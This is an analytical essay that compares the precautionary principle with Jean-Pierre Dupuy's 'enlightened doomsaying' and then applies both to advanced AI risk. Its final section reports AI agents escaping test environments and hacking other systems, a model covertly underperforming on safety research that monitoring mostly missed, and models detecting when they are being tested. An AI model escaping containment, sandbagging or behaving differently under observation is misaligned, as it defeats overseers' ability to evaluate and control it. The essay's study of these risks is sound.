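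The participants also have to time their announcement, because people won't believe them if it comes too early, and they can no longer prevent the flood if they wait until it is close. They therefore have to keep revising their forecast. Once the council strengthens the wall, the old forecast is out of date, and if developers respond by building houses behind the wall, the new forecast soon will be too. Dupuy and Grinbaum conclude that no forecast made at a single time remains valid when the forecasters are part of the system they describe.

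The participants also revise their norms, which is why the assessment is "normative". The city might start by counting only deaths and damaged buildings, and later decide that losing the fishing quarter would matter even if everyone survived. Dupuy and Grinbaum connect this to moral luck, since people will judge the city's choices by facts and values that nobody has yet. They expect the council and the developers to understand words such as "credible" and "sufficiently" differently at first. The participants can agree on these meanings only by using the procedure together.

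Shores asks whether this constant revision undermines the idea of a fixed future. If 2050 arrives without a flood, the participants have to fix a new date or a new disaster. A record of their predictions and the outcomes would then look much like the branching tree that Dupuy wanted to replace. Shores also wonders why people who accept projected time couldn't fix a future without the catastrophe and do what it takes to get there. Dupuy would presumably reply that only fear moves them to act, but that is a claim about psychology and doesn't follow from his theory of time.

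### The London police

Dupuy and Grinbaum give only one example of their method in use, a remark by Sir John Stevens, the head of London's Metropolitan Police. In March 2004 he said that the police had stopped terrorist attacks, that there was "an inevitability" that some attack would get through, and that his job was to make sure none did. They take him to be applying the method intuitively.

Stevens's remark makes sense without Dupuy's method. If the police stop 99% of plots and face 300 of them, there is about a 95% chance that at least one will succeed. An attack is then nearly inevitable in the long run, although the police can expect to stop any particular plot. Plots also recur, so an attack isn't the kind of unique event that Dupuy thinks requires a new method. Stevens's forecast came true in July 2005, when suicide bombers killed 52 people in London, but we can't tell from this whether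 thinking as he did made the police more effective.

Dupuy and Grinbaum acknowledge that a few officials who think this way are still acting separately, and the method succeeds only if all the parties apply it together. It worked in French planning partly because a steelmaker who expected growth could profit by expanding, but a company that expects a climate catastrophe doesn't profit by cutting its own emissions. In Barrett and Dannenberg's experiments, students who knew exactly what they stood to lose still left others to pay.

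Shores's main criticism of enlightened doomsaying is that people who profit from fossil fuels would have to agree on a shared future and then act against their own interests, and some may hope to escape the consequences. He repeats a story by the writer Douglas Rushkoff about five wealthy men who asked for advice on the future. They spent an hour discussing how to control their guards after society collapsed, and one was building a bunker. Shores adds that realising how unlikely agreement is could discourage people from acting. He also quotes Dupuy's admission that enlightened doomsaying is "not a blueprint for political action".

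Childs is more hopeful and writes that Dupuy's model offers a way to break the paralysis over climate change. But his review gives no example of people who acted because they had adopted the model.

### How the participants know that it worked

Dupuy and Grinbaum accept that nobody can be sure in advance whether the method will prevent a catastrophe, and that the final verdict will depend partly on luck. They therefore add a second test that people can apply in the meantime, under which the method is succeeding as long as all the parties agree that they are following it correctly.

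This test has the advantage that people can use it before the disaster, but the parties can all agree and still be wrong. In the coastal city, everyone might approve of the meetings, the forecasts and the revisions while the harbour wall crumbled. Dupuy and Grinbaum make this point in the same papers, where they reject moral theories that judge actions by whether they follow rules, because good procedures, including democratic ones, can lead people "into an abyss".

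The requirement of unanimity also gives each party a veto. A developer who wants to build on the flood plain can deny that the others are following the procedure correctly, and the procedure then fails by their own test. If the others exclude him, they no longer have everyone's agreement.

### Precaution and the alternative side by side

| | Precaution | Dupuy's alternative |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Suspicion of grave or irreversible harm before the science is settled | A catastrophe that the parties agree to treat as part of the future |
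| Standard of evidence | Less than full certainty, judged by the scientific knowledge of the day | No stated threshold, but the image must be credible to the people who have to act |
| Choice of measure | Proportionate or cost-effective measures and, under the Barnier law, an acceptable cost | Actions that would prevent the catastrophe, with no rule for choosing between them |
| Revision | Provisional measures, which the authorities adjust as research comes in | Continuous revision of the forecast and of the norms, including the effects of the forecast itself |
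| Accountability | Public authorities answer for what they did with the knowledge available | The parties judge whether they followed the procedure, and later generations judge the result |

The most serious difference concerns evidence. Credibility depends on the audience, and people often believe vivid stories with little support and doubt dull but well-supported ones. A council could satisfy Dupuy's maxim with a convincing film about a flood that no hydrologist expects, whereas officials applying precaution must at least give a scientific reason for their suspicion. Dupuy's maxim also can't guide anyone until they have selected a catastrophe.

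Neither approach makes it easy to choose a measure. Dupuy complained that the Barnier law gives no coefficient for doing so, but he doesn't offer one either. Two residents may both be convinced that the sea will break through, while one wants a higher wall and the other wants to move the city inland. Precaution gives them a reason to compare the costs of the two plans. Dupuy's image of the flood doesn't help them choose, because it supports both plans equally well.

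The strongest part of Dupuy's alternative is its approach to revision. Authorities applying precaution also adjust their measures, but neither the Barnier law nor Principle 15 of the Rio Declaration tells officials to consider how people will react to a warning. An agency that announces a medicine shortage can cause people to buy up the remaining stock the same day, and one that announces a new sea wall can encourage people to build behind it. Officials who look for a forecast that stays true after publication would make fewer of these mistakes. They could do this while applying the precautionary principle, without treating any catastrophe as inevitable.

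Dupuy's alternative provides less accountability than precaution does. If a city floods under a precautionary rule, a woman who has lost her house can ask what the council knew at the time, which measures it considered, and why it rejected them. A council using ongoing normative assessment could reply that everyone involved had agreed they were following the procedure.

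## Choosing which catastrophe to treat as certain

Dupuy's method starts once people have agreed on a catastrophe, which is hard to do. A coastal city might face a flood, an epidemic that kills half its people, or an explosion at its chemical works. If the participants treat all of these as their fixed future, they have no single image to coordinate on, but they need a reason to choose one over the others.

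Dupuy made a choice of this kind at the start of his 2003 article. He predicted that the industrial way of life could hardly last another half century, because cheap fossil fuel was running out, what remained lay in politically explosive regions, and burning it was heating the planet. He found dangers in most of the remedies. Nobody could guarantee the safety of nuclear plants against terrorists. Coal was plentiful but would worsen the warming. Nanotechnology might one day capture enough solar energy, but with risks that the technologists themselves called "phenomenal".

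Someone who treated a climate catastrophe as certain might therefore want more reactors and faster progress in nanotechnology, while someone who did the same with a nuclear or nanotechnology accident would want neither. Dupuy wanted rich countries to give up their model of growth instead. The instruction to treat a catastrophe as certain supports all three positions equally well, so it isn't a reason to choose his, though there may be other good reasons for it.

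The precautionary principle has the same weakness when there are serious dangers on both sides, as Manson and Sunstein pointed out. But Dupuy's method also stops people from choosing between dangers by how plausible they are. Suppose a council can afford only one of two projects. The first would protect the city from a flood that has a 10% chance of happening this century, and the second from an asteroid that has a one in a million chance. Either disaster would destroy the city. Officials who match their measures to the plausibility of the threat will choose the flood project, but officials who treat both disasters as certain have no reason to prefer it.

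### Godard's four cases

Godard raised the problem of selection against Jonas in his 2002 talk, published in Godard and Lagadec. Jonas's imperative forbids any action that could endanger the survival of humanity, or alter human beings so much that they lose what makes them human, however great the benefits or improbable the danger. But Jonas applied this imperative only to actions that could end in an apocalypse, so people have to know which actions those are before they can follow it. Godard considered four possibilities.

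| Case | Actions that could end in an apocalypse | What follows from Jonas's rule |
|---|---|---|
| A | None | Nothing, because the rule never applies |
| B | Very few | Abstain from those few, if people can identify them |
| C | Many, but not all | Abstain from those many, if people can identify them |
| D | All | Abstain from everything |

The rule is useless in case A. It is also useless in case D, where every action might set off a distant apocalypse, just as a butterfly's wingbeat in Asia might cause a cyclone on the other side of the world. People can't obey a rule against doing anything, and humanity would die out if they tried. Godard observes that once every option includes an apocalypse, people can no longer use the apocalypse to choose between them.

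Cases B and C look more realistic, but both require somebody to sort apocalyptic actions from the rest. Jonas held that technology will always outrun people's ability to foresee its consequences. He wanted a "comparative futurology" to foresee as much as it could, with imagination and fear making up for what science missed. Godard replies that people might imagine in detail how one action leads to the apocalypse and still not be certain that other actions don't lead there in ways nobody has imagined. Because Jonas also asks people to treat a possible apocalypse as certain when deciding, they must treat every action as apocalyptic, which turns cases B and C into case D.

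The argument is a little unfair to Jonas because it counts an apocalypse as possible whenever nobody can rule it out. Jonas could reply that he meant only dangers for which somebody can describe how they could happen. People can't act on dangers that nobody has thought of, and Godard accepts this for his own principle when he says that precaution can do nothing about ignorance. If Jonas gets the same exemption, his rule no longer forbids everything.

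It would still forbid far too much, because inventing a route to catastrophe is easy. Anyone with some imagination can tell a story in which a vaccination campaign or a new telescope leads to the end of the world. To exclude such stories, people have to ask how plausible they are, which Jonas's rule doesn't allow. Godard's conclusion therefore still holds, even if he reaches it too quickly.

Some versions of precaution fail in the same way. Godard recalls that in the contaminated blood case, an official reporting to the Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court, argued for treating any unrefuted hypothesis as valid. In 1998 the Conseil described the principle as requiring decision-makers to prove that there was no risk. Greenpeace had long demanded something similar. Godard thinks the Conseil adopted this indefensible definition in its report only to reject precaution as a basis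 for medical liability. Nobody can prove that a product is free of risks that science hasn't discovered, so officials who followed the definition would have to ban everything, including harmless products. The Barnier law doesn't have this consequence because it calls for proportionate measures.

### Whether the argument also applies to Dupuy

Godard (2006) also makes this charge against Dupuy, arguing in *Le principe de précaution n'est pas un catastrophisme* that the various kinds of catastrophism are not self-consistent. The four cases, however, are about Jonas's rule. Jonas starts from an action and asks whether it could end in an apocalypse, while Dupuy starts from a catastrophe and asks what would prevent it. A city that treats a flood as certain can still build houses on the hill, so Dupuy's method doesn't lead to a ban on all action.

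Dupuy also anticipated the complaint that he lets people turn any fear into a certainty. He reasons as if thinking that a catastrophe is possible were the same as thinking that it will necessarily happen. He insists that this equivalence limits what people should count as possible, rather than making every fear certain. People ordinarily regard countless catastrophes that never take place as possible, but in projected time only present or future events are possible. If Martians never invade, an invasion was never possible, and nobody should have planned for one.

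Requiring people to be ready to say "this will happen" before they call a disaster possible works quite well as a demand for seriousness, because they will name fewer disasters than if they could list them without that commitment. But the exception for an accident weakens the requirement. Dupuy asks people to say only that they will avoid the catastrophe barring an accident, and they could say that about almost anything.

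The constraint that only real future events are possible also can't help anyone choose in advance. Dupuy holds that a catastrophe becomes necessary only by happening, so the council can't know which items on its list are possible in his sense until it is too late.

Requiring a forecast to stay true after people have heard it does not help either. Suppose a village posts guards every night against dragons. It forecasts that dragons will not burn the village, barring an accident. Every morning the forecast turns out to be true, and the villagers can credit the guards. A village that really is in danger from a forest fire, and posts guards against it, has the same experience for as long as the guards succeed. Dupuy wants people to remain vigilant even after a long period of safety. This is wise for the second village but pointless for the first, and only evidence about dragons and fires can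 distinguish the two cases.

Dupuy is in a poor position to ask for that evidence, because he agrees with much of what Jonas says about foresight. In his 2004 preface he writes that human power has become so great that people don't know what they are doing just when they most need to, an impasse he calls total. Godard used a similar premise against Jonas. If nobody can foresee the consequences of technology, nobody can say which of its possible catastrophes to fix on.

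The preface does suggest one way to narrow the choice. Mark Hunyadi, the philosopher who organised the collection, asked whether logic, even metaphysical logic, could motivate anyone by itself. Dupuy answers that it obviously can't. He proposes instead that people look back and judge the present from the end of humanity, as someone might judge a life from its end, and he says readers are free to regard this point of view as a conjuring trick. On this reading, a catastrophe qualifies only if it could wipe out humanity, which would exclude the flooded city and the exploding chemical works.

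But people can imagine extinctions as easily as floods. Dupuy's own example in the preface is a swarm of tiny machines that copy themselves out of control, because of a programming error or a terrorist, and destroy all or part of the biosphere by using up its carbon. Few catastrophes are bigger, yet Dupuy calls this one a pseudo-risk, which can frighten only those who believe such machines are possible and which anyone else can shrug off. He may well be right to dismiss it, but he does so by judging how plausible the danger is, as Godard would, and that judgment rests on chemistry and engineering rather than on his theory of time.

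### When the experts choose

In practice, Dupuy often relies on experts. In 2003, after making forecasts about oil and the climate, he wrote that none of this was uncertain and that the experts knew it. He said they had told successive governments, in vain, and kept quiet in public to avoid causing a panic.

The two forecasts have not been equally accurate. The planet has kept warming, as climate scientists said it would. But Dupuy also wrote that people were no longer regularly discovering new oil reserves and had reached the technical limits of extraction. American oil production then more than doubled in the decade after 2008, as companies learned to extract oil from shale. He expected renewable energy to be "cruelly insufficient" for technical reasons, but the price of solar panels fell by about 90% during the 2010s.

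If a society had treated the exhaustion of oil as certain in 2003, it might have turned to coal, the temptation that Dupuy most wanted people to resist. It would then have prepared for a shortage that didn't come and made warming worse. The experts were right about warming, which was the more important danger. But some expert forecasts deserve more confidence than others, and a method that treats each of them as certain hides the difference.

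Dupuy and Grinbaum's ongoing normative assessment could have corrected the mistake, because its participants keep revising their image of the future and new oil fields are easy to notice. But they would have revised the image because of evidence that the danger was smaller than they had thought, and authorities relax a provisional measure under the precautionary principle for the same reason.

### Jonas's two ideas

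Larrère (2003), in *Le principe de précaution et ses critiques*, offers an explanation of why each approach lacks something the other has. She finds two ideas in Jonas's philosophy. The first is that people have mastered nature through technology and now need to govern that mastery ethically. The second is that catastrophe threatens and people should adopt the worst-case scenario. Supporters of precaution took up the first idea and made it political, so that citizens would take part in technological choices. Dupuy took up the second and tried to give it a rational form.

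Citizens who take part in choosing technologies can argue about which dangers matter, but they don't have to take the worst one seriously. Starting from the worst case makes them take it seriously, but they still have to decide which case that is. Larrère thinks people can overcome both limitations only by understanding nature as complex. That would help explain why catastrophes surprise people, and Dupuy himself had used the complexity of ecosystems to explain this. It is less clear how it would help anyone choose a catastrophe, since a more complex world has more ways to go wrong.

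Democratic debate, which Dupuy left behind, might help more, because it at least settles who should choose. Dupuy distrusts it because he thinks people too often appeal to democracy as an alibi for avoiding the question of transcendence, and he writes that a vote doesn't determine the meaning of existence. That is true, but a city can decide whether to worry first about floods or epidemics without settling the meaning of existence. Ongoing normative assessment also already relies on public debate to settle the image of the future, so public debate has to select the catastrophe.

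Godard and Lagadec give an example of how debate without a standard of evidence can go badly. Some European food companies stopped buying vegetables from farmers who spread treated sewage sludge on their land, and the supermarket chains followed. The companies feared losing customers if the sludge turned out to contain something toxic. Drying and burning the sludge instead cost about twice as much, and nobody had shown that burning was safer. Farmers who used pig slurry faced no such ban.

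Godard distinguishes here between preventing a risk and preventing a crisis. The companies were protecting themselves from their customers' fear, whether or not the sludge was dangerous. A regulator applying the precautionary principle could object that they had not weighed the evidence or compared alternatives. Under Dupuy's maxim it is harder to say what they did wrong, because the image of poisoned vegetables was repellent and credible enough to make people act. Dupuy would hardly approve, since he wants scientific futurology to supply the image. But the science would then have to determine which catastrophe to treat as certain, because the maxim can't.

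### Treating speculation as fact

The German philosopher Alfred Nordmann made a related objection to the ethics of nanotechnology. *If and Then* (Nordmann 2007) criticises arguments that begin with a technology that might be possible and end with a problem that people must deal with immediately. For example, if researchers ever learned to stop ageing, people would have to ask whether withholding the treatment amounted to murder. That hypothetical question is fair, but some enthusiasts drop the "if" and claim that anyone who now doubts such research is complicit in murder, which lets an imagined future displace the present.

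Nordmann's main objection is that ethical concern is limited. People who worry about machines that read thoughts may overlook the electrodes that doctors already implant in the brain to treat tremors and depression, which can change a patient's mood at the flick of a switch. They may also overlook new materials, although plastics were among the most consequential inventions of the twentieth century.

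Nordmann cites Dupuy as an ally and doesn't direct this criticism at him. Still, Dupuy's method has the form Nordmann criticises, since it treats a catastrophe that might happen as one that will. Two differences count in Dupuy's favour. He drops the "if" openly, as a deliberate exercise, whereas Nordmann's targets let it disappear unnoticed. He also does so to prevent the imagined future, while they want people to accept it or prepare for it.

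The point about scarcity applies to Dupuy because his method works only if people keep a catastrophe constantly in mind, and nobody can do this for seventy threats at once. A badly chosen catastrophe therefore does harm even if it costs no money, because it takes attention away from a real danger. This objection applies less to precaution, because its mildest measures, such as monitoring, occupy only a few specialists. But a precautionary public campaign against an imaginary hazard also uses up attention.

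Nordmann proposes separating reasonable forecasts from speculation by looking at what exists now. He exempts global warming from his criticism because governments and the public first established that the trend was real or at least highly plausible, and then looked for ways to slow it down, without having to assume a scientific breakthrough or asking for an ethics of life under water. Nuclear war would pass the same test because the weapons exist, but the swarm of self-copying machines would fail it. This test would give a supporter of Dupuy a better filter than the metaphysics of projected time.

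However, the filter can exclude too much. Nordmann's examples include the minutes of a workshop on connecting brains to computers. Patients could transmit 2 bits a minute in 2002 and 40 a few years later, and the participants calculated that, at a similar rate of progress, patients might communicate about as fast as natural speech by 2020. Nordmann treats this as a typical case of exaggerating what a small success means for the future. The forecast was too optimistic but not absurd, since by 2023 brain implants let two paralysed women produce roughly 60 to 80 words a minute, about half the speed of ordinary conversation. Nordmann's distinction between such devices and mind reading holds up better, because the implants picked up the women's attempts to move their mouths, not their thoughts.

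The German philosopher of technology Armin Grunwald takes a middle position. He thinks speculation has a place in reflection on future technologies if people first clarify what kind of knowledge it rests on, but he classes it as exploratory philosophy rather than applied ethics. If he is right, a society may imagine its own end to learn what it values, but it shouldn't use the exercise to set a budget. Grunwald's position could be compatible with Dupuy's view from the end of humanity, but not with his claim to have found a form of prudence that can replace precaution.

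Dupuy's writing on nanotechnology avoids the difficulty in another way. In *L'éthique en temps de catastrophe*, Gillouard (2020) compares Dupuy with Jonas and the collapsologists, and recommends asking whether a writer thinks the catastrophe is still to come or already under way. In the 2004 preface, Dupuy is mainly concerned with a research programme already under way, whose supporters describe life and the mind as machines and hope to rebuild them. He fears that its practical success will make this description impossible to question, even if it is false. Nordmann calls treating human beings as technical systems a form of hubris, and notes that Dupuy considers it a catastrophe that is already happening and needs no future disaster to make it more serious. People may disagree, but they can examine the programme now without having to choose among imaginary futures.

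The objection about selection is therefore strongest for new and doubtful threats, where Dupuy's method would have to replace precaution, and much weaker where evidence has already identified a danger, as with nuclear war or climate change. In those cases, people know what to fear, and the difficulty is getting them to act. People could use scientific plausibility to choose a catastrophe and then use Dupuy's method to take it seriously, but they would first need something very like the precautionary principle.

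## Precaution and Dupuy's alternative applied to advanced AI

As a threat, advanced AI falls between nuclear war and the self-copying machines that Dupuy dismissed. Powerful systems exist, as nuclear weapons do, and some have already done damage. But nobody has built one that could destroy humanity, and experts disagree about whether anyone will. The precautionary principle is meant for suspected dangers like this one, and lawyers, politicians and AI companies have begun to apply it, though not always under that name.

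### Precaution in law and company policy

In *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025), the law professors Druzin, Boute and Ramsden argue that international law already obliges states to regulate AI that might cause human extinction. They base this duty on the human right to life and on precaution, which they hold to be a general principle of international law. In their view, it is enough that the harm would be enormous and that experts generally agree the risk is not zero. They don't claim that extinction is likely.

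That is a very low bar, since nobody can show that any new technology has zero risk. But Druzin and colleagues have better evidence. They cite a 2022 survey of specialists in language processing, over a third of whom thought AI could cause a catastrophe this century as bad as an all-out nuclear war. They add that the same people put the odds of extinction at 10% or more. This seems to be a mistake, because that figure comes from a different survey, and the first asked only whether such a catastrophe was plausible. The mistake does their argument little harm, since precaution requires only a plausible threat.

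A bigger difficulty is that they describe the principle in two ways. In one version, states may not postpone measures because they lack certainty, as in Principle 15 of the Rio Declaration. In the other, states must exercise "extreme caution" whenever the probability of serious harm is unclear. A government could satisfy the first by requiring companies to test their models, while the second might require it to stop them from building any. The professors also complain that existing rules, including the European Union's AI Act, don't address the risk of extinction. This has become less true since July 2025, when the European Commission published a code of practice in which it asked developers of the most capable models to assess the risk of losing control of them.

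Some companies have taken precautions that no law required. In May 2025 the AI company Anthropic released its model Claude Opus 4 with a set of safeguards called AI Safety Level 3. Its policy called for these once a model could significantly help people with basic technical training to make chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic had ruled out this ability in earlier models. It could no longer do so for Opus 4, though it hadn't established that the model had the ability. The safeguards made the model harder to steal and blocked a narrow range of requests about such weapons. Anthropic called its decision precautionary and provisional. Two months later OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, treated one of its agents as highly capable in biology without definitive evidence that the agent could help a novice cause severe harm.

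These decisions follow the principle closely. The companies had scientific grounds for suspicion, chose measures aimed at the suspected harm, and could relax them if later tests were reassuring. But each company set its own level of safety and judged its own evidence. France's Environment Charter places the duty of precaution on public authorities, who answer to courts and voters, whereas a company can rewrite its policy when it becomes expensive.

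A suspicion about AI can become an established danger within months. In April 2026 a model beat the UK AI Security Institute's small, weakly defended test network for the first time. On 1 December the institute reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra had broken into its hardest simulated company network in every completed run. The test favoured the models because their safeguards were switched off, no one was actively defending the network, and a setup error gave them extra access. Even so, measures to stop people hacking with such models now count as prevention in Kourilsky and Viney's sense.

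Other proposals shift the burden of proof. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit, published a statement calling for a ban on the development of superintelligence, meaning AI that significantly outperforms people at essentially all mental tasks. The ban would last until there was strong public support for development and broad scientific consensus that it could proceed safely and controllably. This resembles the definition of precaution Godard found indefensible, which requires decision-makers to prove that there is no risk. But the statement requires consensus instead of proof, and it covers only one technology, so it doesn't lead to a ban on everything.

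The statement is weakest on how scientists would reach that consensus. If they can learn enough from smaller systems, the ban is provisional, as a precautionary measure should be, but if the only way to learn whether superintelligence is safe is to build it, the ban is permanent. The condition about public support lets people refuse superintelligence even if it is safe, which fits Dupuy's complaint that a debate about risks leaves out much of what a new technology changes.

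Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a similar bill in the US Congress in September 2026. Their Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which has not become law, would pause advanced AI development and outlaw both superintelligent systems and systems with certain "precursor" traits. Banning precursors is sensible because nobody knows where the threshold for superintelligence lies, and developers would have to stop well before they might reach it. It also widens the ban, and the magazine *Reason* objected that the bill would criminalise AI that people already use.

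The February 2026 International AI Safety Report, from a panel led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, describes the general problem as an "evidence dilemma". Governments may adopt measures that prove useless or unnecessary if they act early, or leave people unprotected if they wait for strong evidence. Principle 15 helps only with the second danger, since it doesn't specify which early measures are worth taking.

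### The case against starting from the worst outcome

Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026), in *AI going rogue?*, reject reasoning from the greatest possible harm. They searched two academic databases in September 2024 and analysed 81 peer-reviewed papers on AI and existential risk. Many of these papers defined dangerous AI by its consciousness, sentience or self-awareness, and few considered who owns the computers, how companies use their power, or what governments might do. The reviewers recommend studying how AI is built into society now, since any future catastrophe would have to develop from present conditions.

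Bareis and colleagues cite Nordmann's criticism of arguments that treat a speculative "if" as a fact, and they share his worry that such arguments divert attention from other problems. Regulators who prepare for extinction may neglect the police's use of AI against vulnerable groups, or societies' growing dependence on a few companies' infrastructure.

Their findings are better evidence about the papers than about the danger. A program doesn't need to be conscious to break into a computer network, so a weak argument about machine consciousness doesn't reduce that threat. They chose peer-reviewed work hoping to find the most rigorous arguments, but they report that blogs, books and commentaries dominate this debate, so they may have missed the best ones. Their search also ended before most of the evidence from 2025 and 2026 existed.

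Their proposal is easier to accept than their criticism, and it is compatible with precaution. Anyone trying to prevent a loss of control needs to know who can switch a system off and who profits from leaving it on. Independent testing and secure storage would also help against fraud and theft, so regulators don't always have to choose between present and future harms.

A Californian bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in September 2024 aimed to reduce the risk of catastrophe from AI models "so advanced that they are not yet known to exist". Druzin and colleagues quote this phrase approvingly as a description of a duty, while Bareis and colleagues quote it as an example of alarmism. The wording sounds odd, but a rule that applied only to existing models would always come too late for the next one.

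Another objection is that caution means giving up benefits. In Atlantico's *L'IA va-t-elle nous tuer… ou juste laisser l'Europe sur le bas-côté ?* (2026), Marcel Salathé of the Swiss technical university EPFL argues that the real danger is that Europe will miss the AI revolution. Any judgment of whether a precaution is proportionate should count the benefits it forgoes, which could include new medicines as well as profits. But Europe could catch up later, with some losses, whereas extinction is permanent. Salathé's objection therefore counts strongly against precautions that sacrifice large benefits and reduce the risk only slightly, and much less against those that sacrifice little.

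### What Dupuy and Grinbaum have written about AI

Dupuy and Grinbaum have apparently written little about the catastrophes that present-day AI might cause. Dupuy's main contribution to the subject of AI is historical. His Stanford University profile describes his book *The Mechanization of the Mind* as an account of how the founders of cybernetics, the study of control and communication in machines and living things, prepared the way for artificial intelligence.

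Dupuy drew a warning from this history in *Cybernetics Is An Antihumanism*, a Metanexus essay from about 2008 that deals mostly with nanotechnology and synthetic biology. He argues that engineers used to want mastery over what they made, but those who hope to create a self-organising system succeed only if it does something they didn't expect. He concludes that people will lose control of their creations "by design" rather than through error or terror.

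This describes quite well how companies develop language models. They choose the data and the training procedure, then test the finished model to find out what it can do. But "by design" goes too far, because developers welcome only some surprises. A researcher who hopes a model will find an unexpected proof doesn't want it to find an unexpected way out of its test environment, but the same training can produce both.

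In 1975 biologists met at Asilomar in California, called for a moratorium on some genetic engineering, and drew up rules for themselves. Dupuy's essay says these rules fell apart within a few years because of the pace of technology and the greed of the market. If he is right, voluntary safeguards at AI companies may fail for similar reasons. But historians could tell the story more favourably, because American authorities turned the rules into official guidelines. They then relaxed the guidelines as experiments proved safer than people had feared, which is how precaution is supposed to work.

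Grinbaum addresses AI more directly in *Dual Use Concerns of Generative AI and Large Language Models*, where Grinbaum and Adomaitis (2023) propose that governments treat powerful language models like dangerous biological research, as "dual use research of concern." This American category covers research that could reasonably lead to knowledge or products that threaten public health, the environment or national security. Biologists argued about such research after a team reconstructed the 1918 influenza virus in 2005, and again after others altered a bird flu virus so that it could spread through the air between mammals.

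Grinbaum and Adomaitis take an American advisory board's list of seven kinds of biological experiment that deserve special scrutiny and adapt it to language models. One kind is research that makes immunisation less effective. Their equivalent for AI is models improving faster than the tools for recognising machine-written text. Another is research that makes germs harder to detect, which they compare to unpredictable or undetectable behaviour in digital systems.

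Grinbaum and Adomaitis consider calling a technology dual-use only if it has a demonstrable potential for large-scale harm. This is a sensible limit, since it excludes things like kitchen knives, which somebody can misuse. They then argue that language models are dual-use partly because of "unknown unknowns", misuses that no current test anticipates. These two ideas are in tension, because nobody can demonstrate the potential for a harm that nobody has thought of. Grinbaum and Adomaitis can show, however, that general-purpose systems have many uses, so a list of misuses is unlikely to be complete.

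The proposal is much closer to ordinary precaution than to enlightened doomsaying. In their 2023 paper, Grinbaum and Adomaitis call their framework utilitarian because it weighs a high risk against a high benefit. In 2005, Dupuy and Grinbaum had followed Jonas in calling it irresponsible to weigh such outcomes by their probabilities. Grinbaum and Adomaitis also assume that research and ambitious innovation will continue, and they see part of the framework's value as symbolic, because it would make politicians more aware of how far AI is changing society.

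A moratorium can last long enough for a government to write rules, at least when the government pays for the research. Restrictions on publishing the bird flu research lasted only a few months, but the American government's freeze on funding continued until 2017, and officials lifted it after publishing rules for such research. Private investors, however, pay for most AI development.

Much of Grinbaum's other work on AI concerns language. Cairn.info's *Alexei Grinbaum* lists an article called *Talking to machines*, and the École normale supérieure in Paris introduced one of his lectures by asking whether talking machines change people's relation to language and to the human condition. These questions are not about catastrophe. Dupuy's diagnosis of inaction has to be extended to AI from Dupuy's own writing on nanotechnology and the climate.

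### Whether the uncertainty is beyond probability

Dupuy and Grinbaum thought the concept of probability didn't fit the new threats, but people who work on AI often give probabilities for its dangers. In September 2026 the Center for AI Safety's newsletter reported that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the risk of human extinction within a decade at above 10%. He also judged that current models were low-risk.

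A figure like this is a subjective probability in Savage's sense. Hubinger can have one without having seen any previous extinctions, so the uncertainty can still be expressed as a probability of that kind. But like other probabilities for one-off events, the figure is hard to check even afterwards. If someone trusts two forecasters equally, one who says 10% and one who says 0.1%, and humanity survives the decade, she should still give the first about a 47% chance of having had the better estimate.

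Forecasts about what AI will be able to do are easier to test. In November 2026 the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, wrote that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers would probably arrive in 2027. By the end of 2027, people will be able to see whether the group was right, and they could reasonably give more weight to forecasters with a good record. But a good record on capabilities doesn't show that a forecaster is right about extinction, because extinction also depends on whether the systems would do harm and whether people could stop them.

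The AI Futures Project made its forecast conditional on nobody deliberately slowing AI development by much. Dupuy and Grinbaum complained that climate forecasters treat future policies as independent of the forecast, although people's decisions depend partly on it. This criticism applies even more strongly to AI, since no dangerous system will exist unless somebody builds it. If an estimated 10% risk of extinction frightened governments into slowing development, the true risk could fall and the estimate would be out of date.

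That is a good reason for forecasters to publish two numbers, one assuming companies carry on as they are and one assuming they slow down, but it doesn't show that either number is meaningless.

### What tests and incidents can show

Dupuy's claim that no research can remove the uncertainty fits the evidence about AI less well. The British institute's tests settled a question about hacking that was still open in the spring. Accidents have also provided evidence before any catastrophe. Reuters, citing a Bloomberg report, wrote in December 2026 that the European Commission was preparing formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI, after both had disclosed that AI agents got out of test environments and hacked other systems. These incidents were a fairly clear warning, whereas an ecosystem may show no sign of trouble until it collapses.

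Researchers can also find a problem without understanding it. In November 2026 OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra covertly did worse work on some safety research. In matched coding tasks, the model completed about 10% of graded items when the work was framed as safety research and about 16% when it was framed as capabilities research. Researchers found that the gap had grown during one stage of training, but they didn't find the exact cause, and the company's monitoring mostly missed the behaviour.

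The best support for Dupuy comes from models that can detect when they are being tested. OpenAI's documentation for GPT-6.2 Astra, which the writer Zvi Mowshowitz quoted in a review, reported more signs of this than before. Unlike a volcano, a model might behave differently because it is being observed, which would make a good test result weaker evidence of safety.

An invented example shows the size of the effect. Suppose a company thinks there is a 10% chance that its model is dangerous, and has a test that catches 90% of dangerous models and wrongly flags 5% of safe ones. If the model passes, the chance that it is dangerous falls to about 1.2%. Now suppose a dangerous model recognises the test half the time and behaves well whenever it does. The test then catches only 45% of dangerous models, and a pass lowers the chance of danger only to about 6%.

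This uncertainty comes from the situation and not just from a shortage of data, since repeating a test a thousand times won't help if the model detects it each time. But the uncertainty is not permanent, because researchers can make tests look more like ordinary work or study a model's internal workings instead of relying on its behaviour. They may not succeed soon enough, but Dupuy needed to show that they could never succeed.

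### People who believe the warning and carry on

Dupuy's most important claim was that people fail to act because they don't believe in the catastrophe. The companies that build the most advanced AI models are a good test of this, because their staff know more than anyone about the danger and could refuse to build the models.

Axios reported on 24 November 2026 that many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer thought their companies could safely release their strongest internal models. In tests, these models had been hard to contain or control. Some employees thought the problem could be fixed, while others thought training should stop. Development continued, although OpenAI said new safety requirements might slow its releases, and Anthropic said it might slow down or hold back.

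Dupuy could answer that these employees know about the danger without really believing in it, and that those who do believe in it leave. Stubbs (2026), in *Y a-t-il un pilote dans l'IA?*, describes prominent people in Silicon Valley resigning because they feared that increasingly autonomous AI might kill humanity. But an employee who believes a catastrophe is coming may also stay, because she thinks that a careless colleague would take over her job and that she can do more good inside. Hubinger's views are consistent too, since someone can think that today's models are fairly safe and that later ones may not be.

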